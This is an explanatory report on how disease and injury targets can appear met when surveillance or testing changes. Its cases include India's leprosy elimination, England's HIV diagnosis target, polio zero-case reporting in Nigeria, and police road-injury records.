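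In India, the number of new patients with visible disability appears to have roughly doubled between 2005 and 2014–15. The Press Information Bureau's later figures imply that India had 130,000 to 160,000 new patients in 2005, of whom 2,400 to 3,000 had visible disability. In 2014–15, about 5,800 of the 125,785 new patients did. More careful examination could explain some of the increase, but a real fall in leprosy could not. The figures therefore support Smith and colleagues' view that health workers were finding patients later and missing others altogether.

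The Mumbai hospital that Muthuvel and colleagues studied recorded visible disability in 1 of 60 new patients in 2008 and 8 of 74 in 2015. This is weaker evidence, because the share rose and fell between those years and other clinics send their difficult cases to the hospital.

### WHO's defense of the target

Daumerie (2014) replied to Lockwood and colleagues on WHO's behalf in *Hazards of setting targets to eliminate disease*, which he sent to an email list for leprosy specialists that February. Judging by critics' responses on the list, he stressed the political commitment behind the campaign and a newer target of fewer than one new patient with visible disability per million people by 2020. WHO has argued elsewhere that the call for elimination strengthened political will in affected countries and attracted support from abroad.

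In a 2014 letter to the Leprosy Mailing List, the Brazilian leprosy doctor Jaison Barreto wrote that he had once opposed elimination as a goal because grants shrink once a country achieves it. Years of fieldwork had convinced him that people who work hard toward a target diagnose and cure more patients. The campaigns of the 1990s support this argument, since the target helped health workers find a million patients in India. Barreto thought Brazil reported so many cases because its doctors looked for them and its officials did not hide the results.

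Krishnan Vijay, who worked on leprosy in India, disagreed in another letter to the list. He argued that people in remote villages and urban slums could not be expected to recognize the signs of leprosy and go to a general clinic, and that this was why new cases had fallen so sharply around the time of the declaration.

Barreto and Vijay may both have been right, but about different stages of the campaign. Early on, searching for patients helped a country progress toward the target, because those it found and treated would be off the register by the deadline. Close to the deadline, each additional patient found made the target harder to meet.

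The declaration further weakened efforts to find cases. Lockwood and colleagues report that funding for leprosy agencies had been falling by 5% a year for five years and that staff had lost the skills to diagnose the disease. In India, the leprosy program's health education division closed after 2005. With fewer trained staff and less public awareness, clinics find fewer patients, and the low case counts make it look as if the disease has gone.

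WHO had already replaced the elimination target in 2007 with one based on disability, but it continued to report which countries had achieved elimination.

### India resumes the search

Indian officials later resumed the search for cases, stepping it up from 2012 in 209 districts with high rates of leprosy. Brook, Beauclair and colleagues (2015), in *Spatial heterogeneity in projected leprosy trends in India*, analyzed district figures from 2008 to 2015 and found more new cases where the search had intensified. After allowing for this, they estimated that the rate was falling by only about 0.02 cases per 10,000 people a year, or roughly 2% of the national rate. This slow decline makes it even less likely that leprosy itself had fallen sharply a few years earlier.

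In 2016 the government started house-to-house campaigns, usually twice a year, in areas where leprosy was common. Meanwhile, Govindasamy and colleagues were testing cheaper ways to find patients. In places without a government campaign, village meetings about the early signs of leprosy increased the number of new cases found by 61% compared with similar areas. Training informal health practitioners, or asking patients to check the people around them, added about 40%. But across all the study areas, the increase was not statistically significant, possibly because the government's campaigns were already finding many of the same patients.

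The table shows how the national figures changed. The new-case rate for 2005–06 and the disability share for 2024–25 are estimates based on the government's figures.

| | 2005–06 | 2014–15 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered patients per 10,000 people | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| New cases per 100,000 people | about 11–14 | 9.73 | 7.0 |
| New patients with visible disability | 1.87% | 4.61% | about 2.7% |

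Prevalence and the rate of new cases fell in both decades. The share of new patients with disability rose in the first decade, when India had largely stopped searching for cases, and fell in the second, after the searches resumed. Between 2014–15 and 2024–25, the number of new patients with visible disability also fell from 4.68 to 1.88 per million people, and the share of children among new patients fell from 9% to under 5%. The recent decline therefore looks much more like a real reduction in leprosy than the one before 2005, though the evidence comes from the government's own records, not a new national survey.

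Countries still reported about 172,000 new leprosy cases in 2024, according to The Week's *Leprosy in India* (2026). WHO's *Global leprosy (Hansen disease) update, 2024* lists strong surveillance after elimination among the lessons of earlier efforts. India now aims for zero transmission by 2027, but Deepak (2025), in *A closer look at recent totals*, cited an analysis by Oommen Kurien showing that new cases are not falling fast enough.

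India's new-case count also depends on continued searching. The house-to-house campaigns found 27,428 patients in 2024–25, roughly a quarter of the national total. If the government stopped the campaigns, the count could fall by as much as a quarter within a year, even if leprosy remained just as common.

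## What happens to a target when testing rises or falls along the way?

England has promised to record fewer new HIV diagnoses while testing far more people for the virus. HIV damages the immune system over many years, and people can pass it on long before they feel ill. Modern drugs keep patients healthy and stop them from infecting others, so it helps to diagnose people early. But each person diagnosed through the extra testing also adds to the count the government wants to reduce.

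In December 2021, the government set a target to reduce HIV transmission by 80% between 2019 and 2025. Nobody can count transmissions directly, so the plan used the number of people first diagnosed in England, which was to fall from 2,860 to under 600. England missed the target by a wide margin. News Anyway's *HIV diagnoses fall 23 per cent among Black African heterosexual men* (2026) reports an official count of 2,604 for 2025, about 9% below the 2019 figure. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which compiles the statistics, had already warned that no population group was likely to reach the target, according to the Terrence Higgins Trust, an HIV charity.

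The UK government's *HIV Action Plan for England, 2025 to 2030* (2025) set a new goal of cutting new infections by 90% between 2010 and 2030. UKHSA's *HIV Action Plan monitoring and evaluation framework* (2026) again uses diagnoses as a stand-in for infections. England recorded 5,321 diagnoses in 2010, so the target for 2030 is 532. The count fell by 7% in 2025, to 2,604, and would have to fall by about 27% a year for the next five years to reach the target.

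### How testing in emergency departments raises the count

In April 2022, 34 emergency departments in areas with high rates of HIV began *opt-out testing*. If a patient needs a blood test for any reason, the hospital also tests the sample for HIV unless the patient declines. By late 2026 the program had reached 89 departments, according to NHS England's *NHS A&Es screen 20 million blood tests* (2026).

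Suppose a man caught HIV in 2014 and tested positive in 2024, when he went to an emergency department with chest pain. His infection is ten years old, but it counts as a new diagnosis for 2024. Without the testing program, he might have gone undiagnosed until 2028 or died undiagnosed.

Many of the people the program finds are in this position. More than half of those newly diagnosed in emergency departments had a late diagnosis, meaning that their immune systems already showed damage and doctors found no evidence of a recent infection. This compares with 42% of all new diagnoses in England in 2024. By the end of that year, hospitals at 24 of the first 34 sites had tested 1,377,299 people and made 719 new diagnoses, about one for every 1,900 people tested.

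Emergency departments made 6% of England's new HIV diagnoses in 2022 and 16% in 2025, or roughly 420 people in the later year. Without them, the 2025 count would have been about 2,190, only 24% below the 2019 figure. NHS England reports that the program found more cases, 662 in the 2025–26 financial year, but subtracting all of them would still leave a fall of only 32%. Extra testing therefore made England's progress look smaller than it was, but it was not why the country missed its target of an 80% fall. UKHSA's modeled estimate of new infections among gay and bisexual men also barely changed, from 500 in 2019 to 480 in 2024.

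Testing could matter much more as the count approaches the target of 532. UKHSA estimates that about 6,000 adults in England had undiagnosed HIV in 2024, with a plausible range of 4,600 to 8,900. If transmission stopped completely and clinics diagnosed a tenth of those 6,000 people in the following year, the 600 diagnoses would still put England above its target.

Cutting the program would have the opposite effect. Its funding runs until March 2029, and a later spending review will decide what happens after that. If the government ended it then, the 2030 count could fall by around 400 diagnoses at the current rate, a fifth of the drop from 2,604 to 532. The people who went undiagnosed would still have HIV and would not be treated. But ending the program could not produce the whole reduction. By the detection formula, even if infections halved, the detection fraction would have to fall by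 about 60% for England to record only 532 cases.

Most of these emergency departments also test the same blood samples for hepatitis B, a liver infection that often causes no symptoms. News Anyway's *Hepatitis B diagnoses reach record 15,287 in England* (2026) reports a 17% rise in diagnoses in 2025, which UKHSA put down largely to wider testing. The share of people with hepatitis B in England who have been diagnosed rose from 31% in 2021 to 49% in 2025. WHO's target is 90%, so each new diagnosis of a long-standing infection counts as progress, whereas a new HIV diagnosis counts against England's HIV target.

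### Two official counts of the same year

In May 2026, UKHSA published early HIV figures for the first time. Its *Report on new HIV diagnoses in England* (2026) gave a provisional count of 2,542 new diagnoses for 2025, down from 2,922 in 2024. The agency warned that the figures were probably too low because some clinics had not yet sent in all their reports. The official statistics followed in November.

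| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional count, May 2026 | 2,922 | 2,542 | −13% |
| Official count, November 2026 | 2,789 | 2,604 | −7% |

Anyone who relied on the provisional count would have reported about twice the official decline. The figure for 2025 rose when more reports came in, as UKHSA had warned. Brazil's leprosy count for 2004 was too low for a similar reason.

For 2024, the provisional series has 133 more diagnoses than the official one, or 149 more if one uses the 2,773 that UKHSA first published for that year. This difference is harder to explain, because the provisional series covers only clinics that reported consistently from 2020 to 2025 and so should be smaller. UKHSA does not explain the gap in its provisional report.

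The official series leaves out people who already had an HIV diagnosis when they joined an English clinic, because they probably caught the virus elsewhere. This rule excluded about 2,500 adults in 2024, almost as many as were newly diagnosed. The provisional series may still have included some of them. For White gay and bisexual men, the two series nearly agree on 2024, with 459 diagnoses in the provisional count and 461 in the first official one. For Black African heterosexual women, the provisional count is 488 and the official one 418. This pattern would make sense if more of these women had been diagnosed abroad, but it doesn't prove that they were.

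The same problem affects the baseline for the 2030 target. Until 2015, the surveillance system could not reliably separate new diagnoses from earlier ones made abroad, and UKHSA thinks the 2010 figure may be too high. If so, the target of 532 diagnoses is higher than a true 90% reduction would allow. Even against the unadjusted baseline, the 2,773 diagnoses in 2024 were 41% above a straight line from the 2010 figure to the target. UKHSA gives the gap as 29% because it divides by the actual count instead of the count on that line.

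In May, UKHSA said it needed information on testing before it could tell whether the fall in 2025 reflected less transmission. The November figures included some. Sexual health services tested 11% more Black African heterosexuals than the year before, but the share testing positive fell from 0.37% to 0.27%, so the number of positive results fell from roughly 270 to 220. Finding fewer cases while testing more people is much better evidence of a real decline than a fall in positivity alone, which wider testing can cause. The figures still don't show whether fewer people caught HIV in 2025, because some of those diagnosed in either year had been infected long before.

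### A simulation in which infections fall and diagnoses rise

*Assessing the use of surveillance data* (Mitchell, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2020) used a computer model of HIV among men who have sex with men in Baltimore to examine how far diagnoses can differ from infections when a health service expands testing. Researchers were planning an HIV prevention trial, and someone had suggested judging it by routine counts of diagnoses, which would cost far less than repeatedly testing a large group of volunteers.

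The model follows infection, testing, treatment and transmission. Mitchell and colleagues used 169 versions of it, each with different assumptions that fit the Baltimore data, and ran each version with six prevention programs, for a total of 1,014 simulated trials. In every trial, one population kept its existing services while an otherwise identical one got more testing, treatment and *PrEP*, the drugs that people without HIV take to avoid catching it. The researchers then repeated the trials with only one of the three expanded. Because the model tracks every infection, they could compare the true reduction in infections over two years with the reduction in diagnoses.

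| What the trial expanded | Median amount by which diagnoses understated the reduction | Trials in which diagnoses fell at all |
|---|---|---|
| PrEP | 6 percentage points | all those in which infections fell by more than 20% |
| Treatment | 10 percentage points | 100% |
| Testing | 20 percentage points | none |
| All three | 30 percentage points | 52% |

With an error of 30 percentage points, a program that prevented 40% of infections would appear to have prevented only 10%. When the program expanded testing alone, it prevented infections in every run, but diagnoses always rose, so an official who judged it by the number of diagnoses would have concluded that it had failed.

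If the error were always the same size, it could be subtracted. The error for PrEP was fairly steady, nearly always between 2 and 14 points, but the error for all three measures together ranged from 16 to 134 points. Dividing diagnoses by the number of tests reduced the typical error to 4 points, but the results still varied too much from run to run to be reliable.

Waiting helped more, because extra testing first uncovers a backlog of old infections, and diagnoses follow new infections more closely once that backlog has cleared. In the last year of a four-year trial of all three measures, the median error was 5 points, although it could still reach 32. Diagnoses became reliable enough for the researchers' purpose only in longer trials where at least 84% of men with HIV already knew they had it, and even then the diagnosis figures needed a correction.

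UKHSA estimates that 95% of adults with HIV in England know they have it, so the English count should be a better guide than most. But England keeps adding emergency departments to its program, and testing in each new one uncovers a backlog of undiagnosed infections. England also has no identical population without the program for comparison. The model describes men in a single American city, whereas more than half of the English diagnoses with a known route of infection are in heterosexual men and women.

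Mitchell and colleagues also tried a few runs in which testing fell, though they considered this unlikely in a real trial. In those runs, diagnoses could fall by more than infections did.

### A testing fee in Bangladesh

Testing for COVID-19 fell in Bangladesh in the summer of 2020, around the time the government began charging for it. Recorded cases peaked in early July and then declined, which looked like the turning point of the outbreak. Van Gordon, McCarthy and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating COVID-19 reporting data in the context of testing strategies*, found no change in positivity, the share of tests that come back positive, and concluded that the drop in cases was not evidence of a shrinking outbreak. Cases and tests dipped together again around a religious holiday in early August, and positivity still did not change.

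Their preprint covers 31 low- and middle-income countries. A program searched each country's national figures for dates when the trend in cases, tests or positivity changed. If cases and tests changed together but positivity did not, the researchers attributed the change to testing. If cases and positivity changed but tests did not, they counted it as a likely change in the epidemic. When all three changed at once, either could be the cause, but the researchers still counted these dates as possible epidemic changes. The method correctly sorted the changes in a simulated epidemic, but the researchers describe the categories as rules of thumb.

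Bangladesh is a weak case for the method, as the researchers acknowledge. The country tested people with symptoms, so the share of tests that came back positive also depended on how common other respiratory illnesses were, and it hardly changed over the whole period. The flat positivity in July is therefore consistent with an unchanged outbreak, but it might also have hidden a modest decline. Either way, the fall in recorded cases did not by itself show that infections had fallen. If the government had set a target of fewer recorded cases by August, the testing fee would have helped to meet it by reducing the number of tests.

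### The White House's condition on falling positivity

American officials had anticipated part of this problem. On April 16, 2020, the White House published *Opening Up America Again*, its guidelines for lifting COVID-19 restrictions. Before entering the first phase, a state or region was supposed to show a 14-day decline in either documented cases or positivity. If it used positivity, the number of tests had to be flat or increasing. It was also supposed to have fewer reports of COVID-like and flu-like symptoms, and hospitals able to treat every patient without emergency measures.

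Closing testing sites in a state's worst-affected district could lower both positivity and the number of tests. The condition on test volume stopped a state from claiming progress this way, but it applied only to positivity. A state could also qualify through a fall in cases, for which the guidelines set no minimum number of tests. Bangladesh in July would have qualified through cases but not through positivity.

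The condition also didn't prevent the opposite error. Halving the tests in the hypothetical town raised positivity from 23% to 35%. If the town later doubled its tests, positivity would drop back to 23% with just as many infections. The increase in testing would meet the White House's condition. The town's case count would rise from 350 to 460, but the guidelines required only one of the two measures to fall.

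The requirement for fewer reported symptoms offered some protection against changes in testing, because those reports did not depend on COVID-19 tests. The guidelines were only advice, and governors decided when to reopen, so a state could meet the criteria and stay closed, or reopen without meeting them.

### Why WHO did not claim progress against tuberculosis

Each year, countries tell WHO how many people were newly diagnosed with tuberculosis, a bacterial infection that usually attacks the lungs. WHO calls these diagnoses notifications. They fell 18%, from 7.1 million in 2019 to 5.8 million in 2020. The pandemic had closed clinics, diverted staff and laboratories to COVID-19, and kept sick people at home.

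WHO's End TB Strategy called for the incidence rate, the number of people falling ill relative to population, to drop by 20% between 2015 and 2020. Notifications fell by almost that much in 2020 alone, which could have looked like progress toward the target. The decline measured from 2015 would have been smaller, because countries had been finding more patients each year before the pandemic.

But WHO had defined the target by how many people fall ill with tuberculosis, diagnosed or not, and it estimates that number separately. Its 2021 global report estimated that 9.9 million people fell ill in 2020, only slightly fewer than the year before. The detection fraction had therefore dropped from about 71% to 59%. WHO reported that the incidence rate had fallen by 11% since 2015 and that the world had missed the target. It treated the missing notifications as a sign of harm and estimated that tuberculosis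 deaths had risen for the first time in more than a decade.

The estimate depends more on notifications than this may suggest. For many countries, WHO normally starts with the reported cases and adds an allowance for those that the health system misses. If it had kept the usual allowance in 2020, the estimate would have included much of the drop in diagnoses. For the countries with the largest drops, it instead used models of how the disease spreads. A separate estimate protects a target from changes in detection only if the people producing the estimate notice those changes. The change in 2020 was hard to miss, but they might well overlook a decline of 2% a year.

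WHO later estimated that more people fell ill in 2021 than in 2020, as would be expected if undiagnosed patients had gone on infecting others.

### Food poisoning targets after a cut in surveillance

Staff at FoodNet, the US program behind the earlier pyramid of missed infections, regularly contact laboratories rather than just waiting for reports. The program covers all or part of ten states, which together hold about 16% of the US population. Until July 2025, CDC required these sites to track eight germs. It then cut the requirement to salmonella and the strains of *E. coli* that produce Shiga toxin, which can cause kidney failure. Sites may still track the other six, including campylobacter and listeria. CDC said that funding had not kept up with the cost of tracking all eight.

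The change affects targets in Healthy People 2030, the federal government's list of health goals for the decade, which aims to lower rates of infection with salmonella, Shiga toxin-producing *E. coli*, campylobacter and listeria. All four targets use FoodNet data, with 2016–2018 as the baseline. Surveillance is still required for salmonella and Shiga toxin-producing *E. coli*, but the requirement for campylobacter and listeria ended halfway to the deadline.

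The effect on the campylobacter rate will depend on what each site does. If a site keeps calling its laboratories, nothing changes. If it drops out and CDC removes both its cases and its population from the calculation, the national rate could move either way, because some sites have much more campylobacter than others. The risk of a false success is greatest if a site stops calling but still passes on whatever reports arrive. CDC would then count fewer cases against the same population, and the rate would fall even if just as many people got sick.

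Before the cut, hospitals were detecting more infections because they were replacing traditional laboratory cultures with rapid tests, which look for a germ's genetic material and find infections that cultures miss. This pushed recorded rates up and made the targets harder to reach. A drop in the campylobacter rate after 2025 could therefore come from safer food or from less searching, which may have outweighed the effect of the better tests.

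The deadline hasn't passed, so the two targets could still be met either way. State health departments also report campylobacter and listeria infections to CDC through the ordinary national system, and that reporting would continue even if every FoodNet site stopped looking for them. But the national system relies mostly on reports being sent in, while the baselines come from FoodNet, whose staff actively sought reports. If CDC used the national system to judge the targets in 2030, it would be comparing counts with different detection fractions.

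## Can a report of zero cases be trusted?

Some health programs promise to end a disease. A target of zero cases is the easiest kind to meet by not looking, because once only a few cases remain, the reported count will be zero if surveillance misses just those few.

A count of zero also removes the evidence that exposed earlier problems. In India, the disabilities of new leprosy patients showed that clinics were finding people late. A clinic that reports no patients provides no such evidence. Test positivity doesn't help either, because it is zero whether laboratories find no positives in ten tests or in ten thousand.

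CDC's surveillance manual includes the question "How can you tell if zero means zero?" Incomplete reports may be enough to follow a trend, but a program close to eliminating a disease has to find every case, because any missed case could start a new outbreak.

### The chance of a silent year

Suppose 10 people in a country catch a disease every year, and health services have a 10% chance of detecting each infection. The chance of missing any one infection is 90%, so the chance of missing all 10 is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

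| Chance of detecting each infection | Chance of one year without a report | Chance of three such years in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 11% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | about 1 in a billion |

A single year with no reported cases is strong evidence that fewer than ten people a year are catching the disease if health services detect half of all infections, but weak evidence if they detect only a tenth.

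These figures assume that detections are independent, meaning that health services that miss one infection are no more likely to miss the next. But infections and gaps in health care both cluster. Suppose a war has closed every clinic in one half of the country, so infections there go undetected, while clinics in the other half detect every infection. The average chance of detection is still 0.5. But if all ten infections occur in one cluster, which is equally likely to be in either half, the chance of a year with no reported cases is 50%, not 0.1%. If the cluster stays in the same place, the chance of three such years in a row is also 50%.

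Statisticians use the *rule of three* to work out which event probabilities a result of zero can rule out. If *n* independent trials produce no events, the 95% upper limit on the probability of an event in each trial is about 3/*n*. This limit is the probability *p* at which *n* trials would produce no events only 5% of the time, found by solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

If researchers test 300 randomly chosen residents of a city of one million and find no infections, up to 1% of residents, or 10,000 people, could still be infected. If the test detects only half of infected people, that limit doubles to 2%. Similarly, if an AI model produces no harmful output in 300 independent attempts, its true rate of harmful output could still be as high as 1%.

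Under the rule, a report of zero cases in a year is compatible with an average of up to three reported cases a year. Dividing that average by the fraction of infections that health services detect gives the average number of infections, which could be up to 30 a year if they detect a tenth and up to 6 if they detect half.

### Declaring an outbreak over too early

For many diseases, WHO recommends waiting a fixed time after the last patient recovers before declaring an outbreak over. The wait is usually twice the longest incubation period, so for Ebola it is 42 days. During the 2014–2016 epidemic, new infections appeared in Liberia after several such declarations.

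In *An exact method for quantifying the reliability of end-of-epidemic declarations*, Parag, Donnelly and colleagues (2020) proposed calculating the probability that no more local cases will occur. Officials could declare the outbreak over once that probability reached 95%. The calculation uses daily case counts, the usual time between when a patient develops symptoms and when someone they infect does, and an estimate of how many people each patient infects.

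In the simplest model, which assumes the rate of spread is known exactly, the probability that an outbreak is over is e^(−m), where *m* is the number of people the patients so far are still expected to infect directly. If *m* is 0.2, the probability is 82%. If the health department has recorded only half of the patients, it will calculate *m* as 0.1 and the probability as 90%. If it has recorded only a quarter, it will calculate 95% and could declare the outbreak over, though the true probability is 82%.

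Parag and colleagues proved that random under-reporting inflates the estimated probability that an outbreak is over, whether the share of missed cases is constant or changes over time. Under-reporting can therefore lead officials to declare it over too early, even when that share is constant.

A drop in reporting can be especially harmful near the end of an outbreak, because the missing patients are then the most recent ones, who are the most likely to infect others. The recorded count also falls faster than the number of infections, which makes the disease look less contagious than it is. If reporting stops, officials may start counting days without a case while people are still falling ill.

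To show the effect of missed cases, Parag and colleagues randomly removed cases from Hong Kong's record of the 2003 SARS outbreak. The more cases they removed, the earlier the calculated probability that the outbreak was over tended to reach 95%. They also found that if officials mistake imported cases for local ones, they will wait longer than necessary to declare an outbreak over.

The proof assumes that health services miss cases at random, which would be false if all the missed patients lived in one unsearched district. *Estimation of end-of-outbreak probabilities* describes a newer method that allows for late and incomplete reports, but such a method still needs a realistic estimate of how many cases go unreported.

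### Two silent years in Nigeria

Polio can spread for a long time without anyone noticing. According to *Another look at silent circulation of poliovirus in small populations*, wild poliovirus type 1 paralyzes only about 1 in 200 of the susceptible people it infects, so hundreds of people can catch it between one case of paralysis and the next.

Nigeria's last known polio case began on July 24, 2014. WHO removed the country from its list of polio-endemic countries on September 25, 2015, according to the WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Nigeria removed from list of polio endemic countries* (2015). The Global Polio Eradication Initiative, the partnership that leads the campaign against polio, announced in *WHO Removes Nigeria from Polio Endemic List* that Nigeria had interrupted transmission for the first time. Its evidence was a full year without a case.

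In July 2016, wild polio paralyzed two children in Borno, a state in northeastern Nigeria, and two more fell ill in August. Nnadi, Damisa and colleagues (2017), in *Continued Endemic Wild Poliovirus Transmission in Security-Compromised Areas*, report that the closest known relative of these viruses was last found in Borno in 2013. Polioviruses accumulate mutations as they spread, so a large genetic difference from every known virus points to a long chain of unrecorded infections. The virus had apparently been spreading undetected for about three years, including when WHO took Nigeria off its list of polio-endemic countries. *Survey of poliovirus antibodies in Borno and Yobe States, North-Eastern Nigeria* links the cases to viruses from 2012 and concludes that surveillance had failed for at least four years.

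An armed insurgency had made about half of Borno's settlements inaccessible to polio workers, and no polio work took place in areas held by insurgents. Health workers found all four children in places they could reach, but two of the families had come from places they could not. Reports of paralysis from any cause in Borno rose from 354 in 2015 to 614 in 2016, as health workers searched harder and regained access to some areas. Many paralyzed children had probably gone unreported in 2015.

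There had been warning signs. The edition of *Progress Toward Poliomyelitis Eradication* covering Nigeria up to September 2014 shows that two of that year's six wild polioviruses differed genetically by at least 1.5% from their closest known relatives, which suggests gaps in surveillance. The next edition lists 35 "polio-compatible" patients for 2014, meaning that investigators lacked the laboratory evidence to confirm polio or rule it out.

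*Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* (Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues, 2026) used Nigeria's surveillance records to estimate how confident the country should have been of elimination after 23 months without a reported case. If the virus was infecting at least 1 in 100,000 children in at least one of 774 local districts, Nigeria had only a 5% to 9% chance of finding it in any given month between 2014 and 2016.

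With a 7% chance of detection each month, the chance of detecting no cases for 23 months while the virus is still present is 0.93²³, or about 19%. Nightingale and colleagues started from a 50% chance that the virus had gone. Among 100 countries without the virus and 100 with it, all of the first group and about 19 of the second would detect no cases in that time. A country that detected none would therefore have a 100 in 119 chance, or 84%, of being free of the virus. The full calculation, which uses a different detection chance for each month, gives 85%.

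That leaves a 15% chance that the virus was still spreading. An earlier modeling study, which Nightingale and colleagues describe, used data up to March 2015 and estimated a similar chance, 84%, that the virus had stopped spreading. It also estimated that if the virus remained, Nigeria had a better than 99% chance of finding a case by the end of 2015. The next case did not appear until July 2016, and the study had made only a rough allowance for missed cases.

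The 85% depends heavily on the initial estimate of the chance that the virus had gone. With the same 7% monthly chance of detection, an initial estimate of 20% would rise to 57%, and one of 90% would rise to 98%. Nightingale and colleagues acknowledge that an initial estimate of 50% may be optimistic just after a case. They also treated paralysis reports and sewage tests as independent, although conflict can disrupt both.

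They count the virus's return in 2016 as support for their method, because the estimated 85% probability that Nigeria was free of polio fell short of the usual 95% threshold. The support is modest, since they already knew the virus had returned. Under a looser assumption, that the virus infected 1 in 10,000 children, the model wrongly gave a high probability that Nigeria was free of polio by mid-2015. For the second silent period, the main model gave a 98% probability by August 2020, when Nigeria was certified free of wild polio.

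### Guinea worm in Chad

Guinea worm should be much easier to detect than polio. People usually catch the parasite from drinking water, and about a year later a worm up to a meter long emerges through the skin, often on the leg. Yet Chad reported no cases for about a decade before health workers found ten in 2010.

Those ten people could not have been carrying the worm since 2000, because it emerges about a year after infection. Either it had passed through roughly ten generations undetected, or it had returned from another country. If ten people a year had caught it from 2001 to 2009, each with an independent 10% chance of being reported, the chance of no reports in those nine years would have been less than 1 in 10,000. If the worm had never left, it must have infected very few people, lived where almost nobody reported it, or survived in animals.

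From 2012, health workers in Chad found Guinea worm in dogs, and soon in far more dogs than people. A search limited to people could therefore have covered every village, correctly found no human cases, and still missed the parasite.

### How polio programs show that they are looking

In the late 1980s, the Pan American Health Organization had to decide when to believe reports of zero polio in Latin America. It asked health workers to report every child under 15 with *acute flaccid paralysis*, a sudden weakness with limp muscles that has several causes besides polio. Because these other causes occur at a fairly steady rate, a health service that finds almost no paralysis of any kind is probably not looking for it.

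The original minimum was one case of non-polio paralysis a year per 100,000 children under 15. Countries at high risk of polio now have to meet two standards:

- **Paralysis rate:** health workers find at least two cases of non-polio paralysis a year per 100,000 children under 15.
- **Stool samples:** at least 80% of patients with paralysis give two samples, taken at least 24 hours apart and within 14 days of the start of paralysis, which reach an accredited laboratory in good condition.

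A province with 500,000 children must therefore find at least ten children a year with paralysis from other causes. If it finds ten, tests nine of them properly and detects no polio, its report of zero cases is somewhat credible. If it finds only two, it fails the standard even though it also reported no polio. Searching less would make the province fail, which is the opposite of what happened with India's leprosy target.

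The Pan American program also asked clinics to send a report every week, even when they had seen no paralysis. According to CDC, an evaluation in one country found that local staff reported zero cases without searching for any. The paralysis rate is harder to meet with paperwork alone because it requires actual patients.

Few other diseases have such a convenient check. No similar background rate exists for measles, so CDC looks for indirect evidence, such as whether a country detects the cases travelers can be expected to bring in. It also suggests counting laboratory tests for a disease even when all are negative, but without a known background rate, nobody can say how many tests are enough.

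### How the check can mislead

*Progress toward poliomyelitis eradication* (Whitmire, Wadood and colleagues, 2026) reports that 25 of the 28 countries at high risk of polio met both standards nationally in 2024, up from 21 in 2023. Among states, provinces and similar areas in these countries, 389 of 499 (78%) met both, compared with 358 of 517 (69%) the year before.

National averages can hide weak areas. All five countries in the table met both standards nationally in 2024.

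| Country | Non-polio paralysis per 100,000 children | Patients with adequate samples | Areas meeting the paralysis standard | Areas meeting the sample standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 14.9 | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Kenya | 3.6 | 92% | 77% | 81% |
| Sudan | 2.7 | 85% | 74% | 68% |
| Mozambique | 4.6 | 82% | 100% | 64% |
| Niger | 9.6 | 82% | 100% | 50% |

In Niger, half of the areas fell short on stool samples. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Global Polio Surveillance Action Plan 2025–2026* (2025) warns that national figures can create such blind spots and delay the discovery of outbreaks.

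Checking smaller areas helps, but the same problem can occur within them. A district where health workers can reach only half the children still passes if they find four cases of paralysis per 100,000 in that half. Before the virus reappeared in Nigeria, only a handful of the 774 local districts had missed the paralysis standard more than half the time. Most reported at least ten times the required rate, and rates stayed high in the great majority of districts even in the conflict-hit northeast.

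A very high rate can be misleading. Tuma, Wilkinson and colleagues point out in *Surveillance to Track Progress Toward Polio Eradication* that some reported patients may not have acute flaccid paralysis, while health workers miss others who do. A district can therefore exceed the standard by applying the case definition loosely in the places that are easiest to search.

Even a district that searches well will miss most infections. Nightingale and colleagues assume that health services learn of about 90% of paralyzed children where reporting meets the standard, and that laboratories detect the virus in 97% of adequate samples from infected patients. If 80% of samples are adequate and 1 in 200 infections causes paralysis, the system detects about 1 infection in 290. By the rule of three, a year with no reported polio cases is compatible with up to about 860 infections.

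This is one reason polio programs wait years before certifying that the virus has gone. The original three-year wait came from a 1996 model by Eichner and Dietz, which assumed that every paralyzed child would be reported. Sewage tests can shorten the wait because they also pick up the virus from people without symptoms. Programs check the tests by measuring how often samples contain other common gut viruses. At least 80% of a country's sampling sites should find them in more than half of their samples, but only 10 of the 28 high-risk countries met this standard in 2024. Coverage can also be low. In Nigeria between 2014 and 2016, the sampling sites covered only about 3% of the average district's population.

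Recorded wild polio cases worldwide fell from 176 in 2019 to 140 in 2020, but the search for cases also weakened during the COVID-19 pandemic. Laboratories in the global polio network tested 33% fewer stool samples in 2020 than in 2019, and the share of high-risk African countries meeting both standards fell from 67% to 48%. The number of viruses with no close known relative rose from 5 to 18. Tuma and colleagues took this rise as a sign of gaps in surveillance, so at least part of the fall in cases may not have been real.

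Samples can also fail to reach a laboratory. Since October 12, 2025, border closures have disrupted shipments from Afghanistan to the laboratory in Pakistan that tests its samples, leaving a large backlog, according to WHO's *Statement of the forty-fourth meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). Sixty-four of Afghanistan's sewage samples from 2025 had tested positive for wild polio, compared with 113 from 2024, but WHO cautioned that the untested samples could change the 2025 count.

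## Do injury and hospital targets show the same effect, and does it take dishonesty?

Surveillance misses many infections because they cause no symptoms. A serious injury such as a broken leg is much harder to overlook, but it enters the official figures only if a police officer, an employer or a hospital records it, and the share of injuries they record can change.

### Road injuries in England

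In March 2000, the British government promised to cut the number of people killed or seriously injured on the roads by 40% from the 1994–98 average by 2010. It measured progress with police records, known as STATS19. An injury counted as "serious" if the person was admitted to hospital or had one of several listed injuries, such as a fracture or concussion, even if they weren't admitted.

Gill, Goldacre and Yeates (2006), in *Changes in safety on England's roads*, compared the police records with hospital admissions for traffic injuries.

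| Per 100,000 people in England | 1996 | 2004 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killed or seriously injured, police records | 85.9 | 59.4 | −31% |
| Admitted to hospital | 90.0 | 91.1 | +1% |
| Admitted for at least two days | 49.8 | 45.8 | −8% |
| Killed, police records | 6.2 | 5.4 | −13% |
| Children killed or seriously injured, police records | 58.8 | 34.4 | −41% |
| Children admitted to hospital | 107.8 | 97.3 | −10% |

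Since the police definition covers everyone admitted to hospital, the police figure should have been the higher of the two. It was lower in every year, so the police were certainly missing some serious injuries. It is harder to tell whether they were missing a growing share.

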